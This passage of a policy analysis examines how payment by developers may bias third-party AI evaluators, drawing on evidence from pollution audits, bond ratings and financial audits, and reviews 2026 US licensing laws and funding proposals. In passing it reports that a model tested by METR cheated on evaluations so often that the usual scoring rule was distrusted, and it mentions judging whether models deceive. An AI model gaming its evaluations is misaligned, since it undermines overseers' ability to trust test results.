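If all four hold, findings should shift towards what the developer wants, even if nobody lies. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts to get account data out of a model and 12 succeed (4%). The evaluator reviews those 12, decides that four were unrealistic and two came from its own mistakes, excludes all six, and reports 6 out of 294 (2%). Each decision may be right. But an evaluator worried about next year's contract has little reason to review the other 288 attempts, some of which may have failed only because a tester made a mistake.

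Only a handful of developers build the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses one of them loses a large share of its possible clients. Developers may also struggle to replace an evaluator, because only a few dozen organisations test these models and dropping METR after a harsh report would attract attention. But large consultancies are entering the market, which gives developers more choice. A developer that decides what the evaluator tests can also get a better result without replacing the evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that companies may test their models for show, to reassure the public, without sincerely wanting to find problems.

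Evaluators also have reputations to protect. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of bond-rating agencies, sets out the argument that investors' trust is worth too much to an agency for any single fee to justify risking it. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) presents the critics' reply that neither the fear of a damaged reputation nor the fear of penalties deters agencies enough. The reputation argument is strongest for an evaluator with many clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many AI assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

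Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, can't stop the hope of future access from shaping a current evaluation, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. In his invented example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary, and the evaluator worries that anything short of a glowing report will cost him both the job and his next invitation to evaluate. An evaluator that takes no money from developers still has reason to worry about the next invitation if it needs their permission to return.

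If the developer and evaluator agree in advance on a protocol covering the tasks, the number of attempts and the treatment of faulty runs, the evaluator has less discretion and can't discard awkward results later. However, testers of a new model have to follow up surprises that no protocol anticipated. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that METR didn't trust the figure produced by its usual rule for handling cheating.

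Outsiders can catch a lenient evaluator when its tasks and traces are published, and once a model is on sale, anybody can test how easily it reveals forbidden information. But outsiders can't repeat tests of an unreleased model or check claims about its training, and some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. A column in the Financial Express, *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, accepts that evaluators should withhold instructions for misuse, but argues that a company's objection to the wording shouldn't keep a finding from being published.

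A deployer can also replace its evaluator, but it may want bad news, as the bank does before launch. Once the bank has announced its new agent, it may instead prefer a vendor that finds nothing serious. In finance, *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors can similarly shade a company's rating to suit the client's position, and that this bias shrinks when the company has sophisticated investors.

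### When leniency pays

An invented example shows how the chance of exposure affects the evaluator's choice. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault, and a critical report would give it a 60% chance of losing contracts worth $3 million. The expected cost of honesty is $1.8 million. If the evaluator plays down the fault and somebody exposes it, the damage to its business will be $10 million. On money alone, leniency pays unless the chance of exposure exceeds a break-even point:

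break-even chance of exposure = expected loss from a critical report ÷ loss from exposure = 1.8 ÷ 10 = 18%

The real chance of exposure could easily be lower. The fault has to cause a visible problem, somebody has to connect that problem to the evaluator's report, and the evaluator has to be unable to blame an honest mistake. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of exposure is 10%.

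The delay before exposure also favours leniency. A strict evaluator would lose the contracts this year, but exposure for leniency might come three years later. If the evaluator discounts future losses by 10% a year, the $10 million loss is worth about $7.5 million today, and the break-even chance of exposure rises to 24%.

Mild leniency may pay better than gross leniency. If calling the fault "minor" saves the full $1.8 million and carries a 15% chance of exposure, the expected gain is $0.3 million. If describing it accurately on page 40 but leaving it out of the summary saves half as much and carries a 2% chance of exposure, the expected gain is $0.7 million. The most likely sign of bias is therefore a true finding placed where few readers will see it, which is also the hardest sign to prove.

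The example assumes the evaluator is motivated only by money. Many people in this field took the job because they worry about AI, and some would publish a critical report whatever the financial consequences. The calculation shows the financial pressure on them and on the managers who have to pay their salaries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such pressure changes findings comes from an Indian experiment on pollution audits. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the class that the experiment covered hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits and sent the report to the plant and the state regulator.

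Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new rules.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
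| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees an audit | A central pool, 45,000 rupees an audit |
| Who checked the readings | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Bonuses in the second year |

The repeat readings gave the researchers an independent measure of the truth, which studies of evaluators usually lack. The colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system.

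Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. The most striking case in J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre to which the four economists belong, is particulates (soot and dust). Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just under the limit, when only 19% were. Such reports were presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than reports of very clean plants, so the auditors seem to have understated pollution only enough for plants to pass.

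Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, which would bring the rate down to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

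The old system already had several of the protections that people now propose for AI. Regulations set the report's format and the pollutants it had to cover. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for inaccurate reports. These rules did little good because almost nobody checked the readings.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same researchers examined whether reputation kept auditors honest. Of the 17 audit firms whose accuracy they could measure under the old system, 15 reported less pollution than the repeat readings showed, although the difference was statistically significant for only seven. The firms ranged from no bias to severe under-reporting. The head of the regulator said the board knew which auditors were good.

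Accurate auditors survived in this market and seem to have earned more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, but with so few firms, the difference could be chance. Accurate auditors' clients also suffered fewer costly penalties. The researchers think this is most likely because cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they were clean, while dirtier plants hired lenient ones. If AI works the same way, a developer with a safe model has a good reason to hire a strict evaluator, and the bank can learn something about the model from the choice of evaluator before reading the report.

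The experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid, because the new system changed the choice of auditor, the payer, the price and the checking all at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could easily undermine higher fees with side payments if nobody checked the readings. In the invented example above, an evaluator that faced a 20% chance of a revealing check would be just past its break-even point. An auditor that falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of being checked, would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

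Low prices may also explain some of the false reports. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so an auditor who charged 24,000 had probably skipped some of the measurements. A plant that paid more might have received better data.

### Bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The two largest agencies once charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

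*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher ratings until July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy can't explain why the gap closed.

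S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase came only from bonds with a greater conflict of interest, those that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. That is small for one bond, but investors lost the same amount, and they hadn't agreed to the change.

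The study shows that S&P's ratings depended on who paid, but not which ratings were right. It could check them only against another agency's opinion, not against repeat readings like those in Gujarat. S&P may have been too generous after 1974, or too harsh when investors paid. Issuers that pay may also share more private information, which could justify some of the higher grades. Comparing how often bonds with each grade later defaulted would help separate these explanations.

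Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that point towards bias. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the bundles more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

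### Financial auditors

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. Enron is famous because the audit failed, so it can't show how often fees change an auditor's opinion. Koivula and Tlaie also say empirical work finds a systematic bias towards management, but they give no figures.

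Duflo and colleagues summarise a 1997 psychological argument by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. On this view, an auditor can be sincere and still biased. This would explain the evaluator who rechecks only awkward results, and it would mean that rules against lying do little to prevent bias.

The Gujarat results suggest that "impossible" is too strong, because the same auditors became far more accurate when their incentives changed. But those auditors mostly had to record readings. Accountants have to make judgements, such as how much of a customer's debt a company will collect, and a biased judgement is harder to catch than a false number. AI evaluators both count how many attacks succeed and judge whether a model's behaviour amounts to deception.

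### Evidence about AI evaluators

The direct evidence about AI is mostly testimony. Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She then asked what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand, and the evaluators are anonymous. It is still useful evidence that some of them feel pressure to protect their access, but it doesn't identify any finding that changed. METR has publicly acknowledged a similar incentive.

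A developer can also affect an honest evaluator's findings by limiting what the evaluator learns. CNBC reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the people OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes Balesni's account of the dismissals. If employees keep quiet, an evaluator could report everything it learns and still miss the most important fault.

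Some reports do criticise developers, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, but METR takes no money from developers. Its assessment shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer and risk losing access, but it is weak evidence of how an evaluator would act if it could also lose a fee.

Dave and colleagues simulated what they call evaluator capture, the risk that an evaluator's dependence on developers' money makes its results less informative. They changed their simulated AI market so that the evaluator was a company that charges developers for submissions. Each developer could pay to submit several attempts a month and have the best one count. Paying developers also learned roughly how a new benchmark weighted different abilities, and some had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

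The simulated evaluator never slants its findings, so the simulation covers only the privileges that developers can buy openly. It doesn't test the argument above, in which a paid evaluator makes a series of lenient judgements.

The effects were tiny. In two runs with language models as the decision-makers, the gap between developers' scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008, or about one point on a 100-point scale. Market concentration fell slightly in those two runs but rose slightly in 30 runs with fixed rules, and neither change was clearly more than chance. One developer gained about eight points of market share, apparently by making good use of the extra submissions, while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

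The researchers tried to make the effect easy to see by removing the usual delay in reporting scores and making early access strong enough to stand out from random variation. Even so, the result gives little reassurance about real evaluators, because the size of the simulated effect depends on numbers the researchers picked. Dave and colleagues say that two runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size.

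No field study seems to have compared what paid and unpaid evaluators report about the same AI model. Such a study would need evaluators of similar skill, the same version of the model, equal access and a way to check the findings later. If paid evaluators missed serious faults 29% of the time and others 6%, as with the false passes in Gujarat, about 40 reports from each group would probably reveal the difference. If the rates were 10% and 5%, it would take more than 400 from each. There are a few dozen evaluators in the world, so a moderate bias could go undetected for years.

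Anthropic may soon allow a small comparison between Faculty and unpaid non-profits, but readers would have to work out whether any disagreement came from payment, skill or methods.

### How far the comparisons carry over

| | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Bond ratings in the 1970s | Tests of unreleased AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the payer go elsewhere? | Yes, to dozens of audit firms | To a limited extent, with two dominant agencies | To a limited extent, though large consultancies are arriving |
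| How much judgement does the work need? | Little | A lot | A lot |
| Can an outsider check the result? | Yes, by repeating the reading | Partly, by waiting for defaults | Rarely before release |
| Measured effect of the payer or the system | 29% false passes, cut by about 80% under a package of changes | Ratings up by a fifth of a category | None measured |

The Gujarat experiment has the strongest design, but its figures are the least likely to apply to AI. Its auditors were paid less than a proper audit cost, in a market where everyone involved already thought the reports were unreliable. AI evaluators work on a few prominent models, and developers that pay for evaluations usually have engineers who can tell whether the evaluator did the work, so invented data is probably rare in AI evaluation. But the Gujarat auditors misreported measurements that someone else could repeat. AI evaluators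 can more easily be lenient without anyone noticing, and their tests are less likely to be repeated.

The bond market resembles AI evaluation more closely, because rating agencies also sell expert judgements that nobody can check immediately. Jiang and colleagues measured a modest change, which came only from bonds with a greater conflict of interest. By analogy, a developer's payment would matter little on a routine test and more on a finding that could delay a flagship model. But a rating agency in the 1970s had rated thousands of bonds, and investors could compare its ratings with defaults, whereas AI evaluators have no such record yet.

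These comparisons make some bias towards the payer likely, but they don't show how large it is in AI or justify assuming that any particular paid report is wrong. Dave and colleagues note that leading developers tie decisions about releasing models to capability thresholds they set themselves. If evaluators behave like Gujarat's auditors, results should cluster just below those thresholds. Anybody with enough published scores could look for that pattern, although a developer that stops training or adds safeguards just short of a threshold would produce the same pattern without any bias in the evaluation.

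## Ways to pay, license and check evaluators

Reducing bias in findings requires changing who pays the evaluator, who chooses it, who checks its work or who reads the result. Most proposals for AI would make fewer of these changes at once than the Gujarat experiment did, and the laws that American states passed in 2026 mainly govern who may work as an evaluator.

### Pooled and government money

Developers can pay evaluators through a pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each company would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and select the assessors.

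Under this formula, a developer owes the same amount whether the evaluator works for one week or ten, so it saves no money by arguing for a shorter test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, prefer a fee based on the expected work, including the number of model families and the complexity of the assessment. That is fairer to a company with one small model, but it gives every company a reason to insist that its latest change is too minor to test.

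A voluntary fund also depends on the goodwill of the companies it helps police. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, so it couldn't take the money back after a ruling it disliked. But the board needs more money from Meta to keep operating. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that requires companies to pay in advance. US law already requires listed companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors.

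If the government funds an evaluator, developers don't pay for it, but its budget depends on politics. Public pay scales also make it hard to hire people whom developers want. Government and industry can also share the cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and committees separate from the sponsors evaluate its projects.

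### Assignment and fixed fees

Pooling achieves little if the developer still picks the evaluator that the pool pays. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the work passes through several hands:

1. A designation body licenses evaluators for particular kinds of work and later reviews what they did.
2. A separately governed fund administrator collects the companies' fees and invites licensed evaluators to bid.
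3. Each bidder submits a plan that names the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it will need.
4. A committee rules out inadequate plans, compares the prices of the rest, and shares the work among evaluators of similar quality.
5. The developer may object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose another.
6. The fund pays as the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and submits its report.

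The evaluator gets paid if certified staff followed the plan, whatever they found. It earns no bonus for finding more faults, which is sensible because an evaluator paid per fault would soon report trivial ones. Neither the companies nor the evaluators may help govern the fund.

An assigned evaluator still needs the developer's cooperation. The developer may answer questions slowly, and the most useful logs may be missing. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending access disputes to an arbitration authority with binding powers. They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding records.

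A fixed fee prevents the developer from paying more for a better result, but without assignment the developer can still withhold the next contract. A fixed fee also rewards doing less work. If an evaluator receives $400,000 and its team costs $40,000 a week, stopping after six weeks instead of eight adds $80,000 to its profit. Paying in stages would catch a missing report but not a shallow one, so somebody has to read the evidence.

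Two of the paper's authors, Kalkar and Chowdhury, list the evaluation company Humane Intelligence among their affiliations. The paper recommends that independent evaluation cover companies that use AI as well as those that build the most capable models, which would greatly enlarge the market for evaluation firms. It also recommends more research on a testing programme that two of its authors run. However, it proposes banning evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, which would cost some firms a lucrative business. Goodfire, which helps OpenAI's researchers improve models, would probably have to choose between that work and evaluating OpenAI's models.

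### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. California's AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets a full waiting period only for people who move from a company to its auditor. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the bill's text, an auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the audited company in the previous 12 months. People also can't seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

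An earlier draft would have barred testers from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. A tester can therefore apply to the developer for a job immediately after signing a report. The evaluator in Bak-Coleman's invented example would have to stop his job talks during the audit, but he could still write the report with the hope of being hired later.

A longer ban would make evaluation a less attractive career, because it would shut people out of the companies that pay best.

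### Repeat testing

A second evaluator can repeat a random share of the tests without warning the first, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If each test costs $400,000 and the fund repeats one in five, the average cost per test rises by $80,000. Kalkar and colleagues propose reserving money for repeats, which neither the contributing companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

A model test is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 5%, and two honest evaluators make 100 attempts each. Their counts of successful attacks will differ by four or more about a quarter of the time, so one might report 3% and the other 7%. With 2,000 attempts each, chance would almost never produce that gap. The original test plan therefore needs enough attempts for a repeat to expose a lenient evaluator. The developer also has to keep the tested version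 available, perhaps long after customers have moved to a newer one.

Two evaluators that use the same judge model will repeat its mistakes. And some findings, such as whether a model meant to deceive, are judgements that a second tester can dispute but not measure. For such findings, Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of licensed evaluators who had no part in the first assessment. They borrow the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense.

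### A right to publish

Evaluators with a right to publish can report a fault even if the developer objects. But a full report may contain trade secrets or instructions for misuse, so Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different versions:

- The evaluated company and the designation body get everything, as does a regulator or court that has to act on it.
- A deployer gets the findings about its own system. The bank would learn how the rented model behaves inside its support agent, without the developer's confidential details.
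- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous results combined from many evaluations.
- The public gets a statement with required sections on the scope, the overall result and the limitations.

The designation body would hold both the full report and the public statement, so it could notice if the statement misrepresented the report. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, readers have to rely on Apollo's account of what OpenAI asked it to remove.

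A short public statement such as "no material deficiency" can still mislead if, for example, the evaluator tested the model only in English and the bank's customers write in five languages. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told CalMatters that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. Sharing results would put more pressure on a careless evaluator than a public statement would.

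### Accreditation

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. If it were applied to AI, an outside body could check that an evaluator's staff can run the harness, that its test environments are isolated, and that someone else could reconstruct a score from the records. Such a check might have caught the misconfigured environments that let models reach real companies in 2026.

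However, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, proof that an evaluator applies a method properly doesn't show that the method supports the conclusion. For example, a laboratory could have run τ-bench's airline tasks without error and still passed an agent that never replied.

Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet. They would begin by licensing evaluators on what a licensing body can check now, such as expertise and written procedures, and require validated methods as those appear. Each licence would cover a defined kind of work, so an evaluator approved to assess classroom tutors wouldn't automatically be approved to assess hacking ability. They also suggest proficiency tests like those in forensic science, where laboratories receive samples with known answers. An AI evaluator might receive a model with a planted fault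 among its ordinary work, without knowing which one it was.

### AVERI's assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of leading developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit.

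| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the developer | The best of current practice; their baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the developer's word | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
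| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the top level should be reliable enough to support agreements between nations.

The level describes the audit, not how well the model did. A model found dangerous in an AAL-2 audit would still have a higher level than a safe model with only an AAL-1 audit. Developers will be tempted to advertise the number as a grade for the model. For the bank, "AAL-1" is a warning that much of the evidence probably came from the company selling the model.

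Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If an auditor tested a model with a particular filter switched on, the conclusion should expire when the developer removes the filter. The auditor would need some continuous monitoring to detect the change.

AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that employs two of the paper's authors. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, because it pays when a bad model passes. It also wants to sell policies, and the paper recommends that governments require leading developers to have explicit cover for AI risks when they sell to the public sector. Other authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get much of the auditing work. The Decoder reports that AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies.

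### The rules in late 2026

An independent verification organisation is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table compares the main American measures on these bodies or on AI auditors. The entries for Illinois, Connecticut and Congress come from Kalkar and colleagues, and a dash marks a point their summary doesn't cover.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo evaluation | Who may evaluate | Who pays | What becomes public |
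|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | Nobody | Organisations that the state designates | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | The criteria for designation; findings need not be public |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Nobody new | Registered auditors, for audits of compliance with state law | The audited company may pay | Details of each auditor; the report goes to the audited company |
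| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | "Competent" and "financially independent" auditors | – | – |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot | Nobody; companies volunteer | Up to five organisations that the state approves | – | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce | – | – |

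SB 813 creates a list of approved evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must judge an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. The assessed company may pay the evaluator, but not on terms that depend on the result. Each approved evaluator must report to the state every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found about any model.

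According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers equally strong reasons to buy an assessment and to seek an easy one. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

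The remaining weakness is that clients still pay the evaluators that the government designates. Kalkar and colleagues note that credit-rating agencies also had government designation before the 2008 crisis, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. California's designation may even make a lenient report more persuasive, although the state can withdraw it over a conflict of interest.

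AB 1405 covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so nobody needs to register to test the bank's refund agent for accuracy. If the bank hires a firm to check whether the agent complies with Californian law, that firm will have to be registered from 2029. It can't be the consultancy that built the agent, because the law forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. Accountancy firms can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

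The governor has since brought the timetable forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that his executive order calls for the SB 813 criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and key work on the register by 1 December 2027.

Illinois is the only state in the table that will require developers to undergo audits. Who pays for them depends on what "financially independent" means there. If it rules out any payment from the developer, someone else has to pay. If it allows an ordinary audit fee, as California does, the auditor will still have a financial incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again.

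Connecticut's pilot assesses AI systems against state risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. That should be harder because the state sets the standards and allows at most five evaluators.

In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments twice a year to verify that the largest developers are reducing catastrophic risks. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because small evaluators could hardly survive a suit over a major accident. But it also reduces what a lenient evaluator would lose if exposed, and in the previous section's example that potential loss was one of the few financial reasons to be honest.

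Koivula and Tlaie report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent assessments in some situations. Developers choose whether to sign the code, and the AI Act only recommends outside evaluators.

None of these measures requires an evaluation of the bank's refund agent. Most focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far above the harm from a wrong overdraft refund.

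### California's November report

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from the four experts he had convened in September. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts want the state rather than the companies to set baseline standards, and independent testing to be mandatory during training, development and deployment.

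CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a California proposal to license evaluators. The state could revoke a licence for lack of independence or expertise, and would consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting developers hire evaluators. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment by officials would relieve some of that pressure, since an evaluator wouldn't need the developer's goodwill to get its next job.

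Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the money going to CalCompute, a public computing project. This would make each extra test more expensive. If the surcharge were 10%, a voluntary $1 million evaluation would cost a developer $1.1 million. That matters less if the law fixes how much testing a developer needs, but the surcharge is still an odd choice for a state that wants more testing. A levy on developers' spending, like Koivula and Tlaie's, wouldn't raise the price of each test.

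The recommendations aren't law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Objections

Critics say there are too few qualified evaluators for compulsory testing. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on how much the law covers. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI takes about 500 person-days. If six developers each needed two assessments of that size a year, they would take 6,000 person-days, or about 27 people working full time. But Apollo is examining only one kind of misbehaviour. If full audits took five times as long, they would need around 140 people, and METR has fewer than 50. Extending compulsory testing to thousands of deployers would be impossible for now.

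Conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage worse, because people with the right skills have often worked for a developer. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the fund on training and new entrants, and letting specialists work together under one lead organisation. Those steps will take years, so a law that starts with the largest developers seems more realistic than their broader plan.

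Compulsory evaluation may also encourage developers to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CalMatters that this can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. He is probably right about some companies. A developer that invites an evaluator because it wants to find faults will show it more than the law requires. But the companies that most need testing are the least likely to invite an evaluator. Legislators can set a low minimum for everyone and allow voluntary work beyond it, provided that the evaluator says which parts were compulsory.

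A licensing body can become too close to the industry it serves. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The state needs their knowledge, but they could favour methods that their own models already handle well. Established evaluators could also press for requirements that keep newcomers out. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop the designation body from carrying out evaluations, and have it inspect random, high-risk and disputed cases. These arrangements would make it harder for industry to control the licensing body, but a government could still approve weak standards if it wanted them.

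Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets, especially if an assigned evaluator tests a rival soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues would add security checks on evaluators and withdraw the designation of any that mishandled information.

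Confidentiality causes a different problem for the bank. It could give an evaluator every refund conversation, but it has no record of how the developer trained the model. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software company for its data and couldn't supply it completely or on time when the state's auditor asked for it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to share such information directly with the evaluators of systems built on their models. Otherwise, the bank would have to negotiate access in its contract with the developer, and a small bank probably wouldn't get it.
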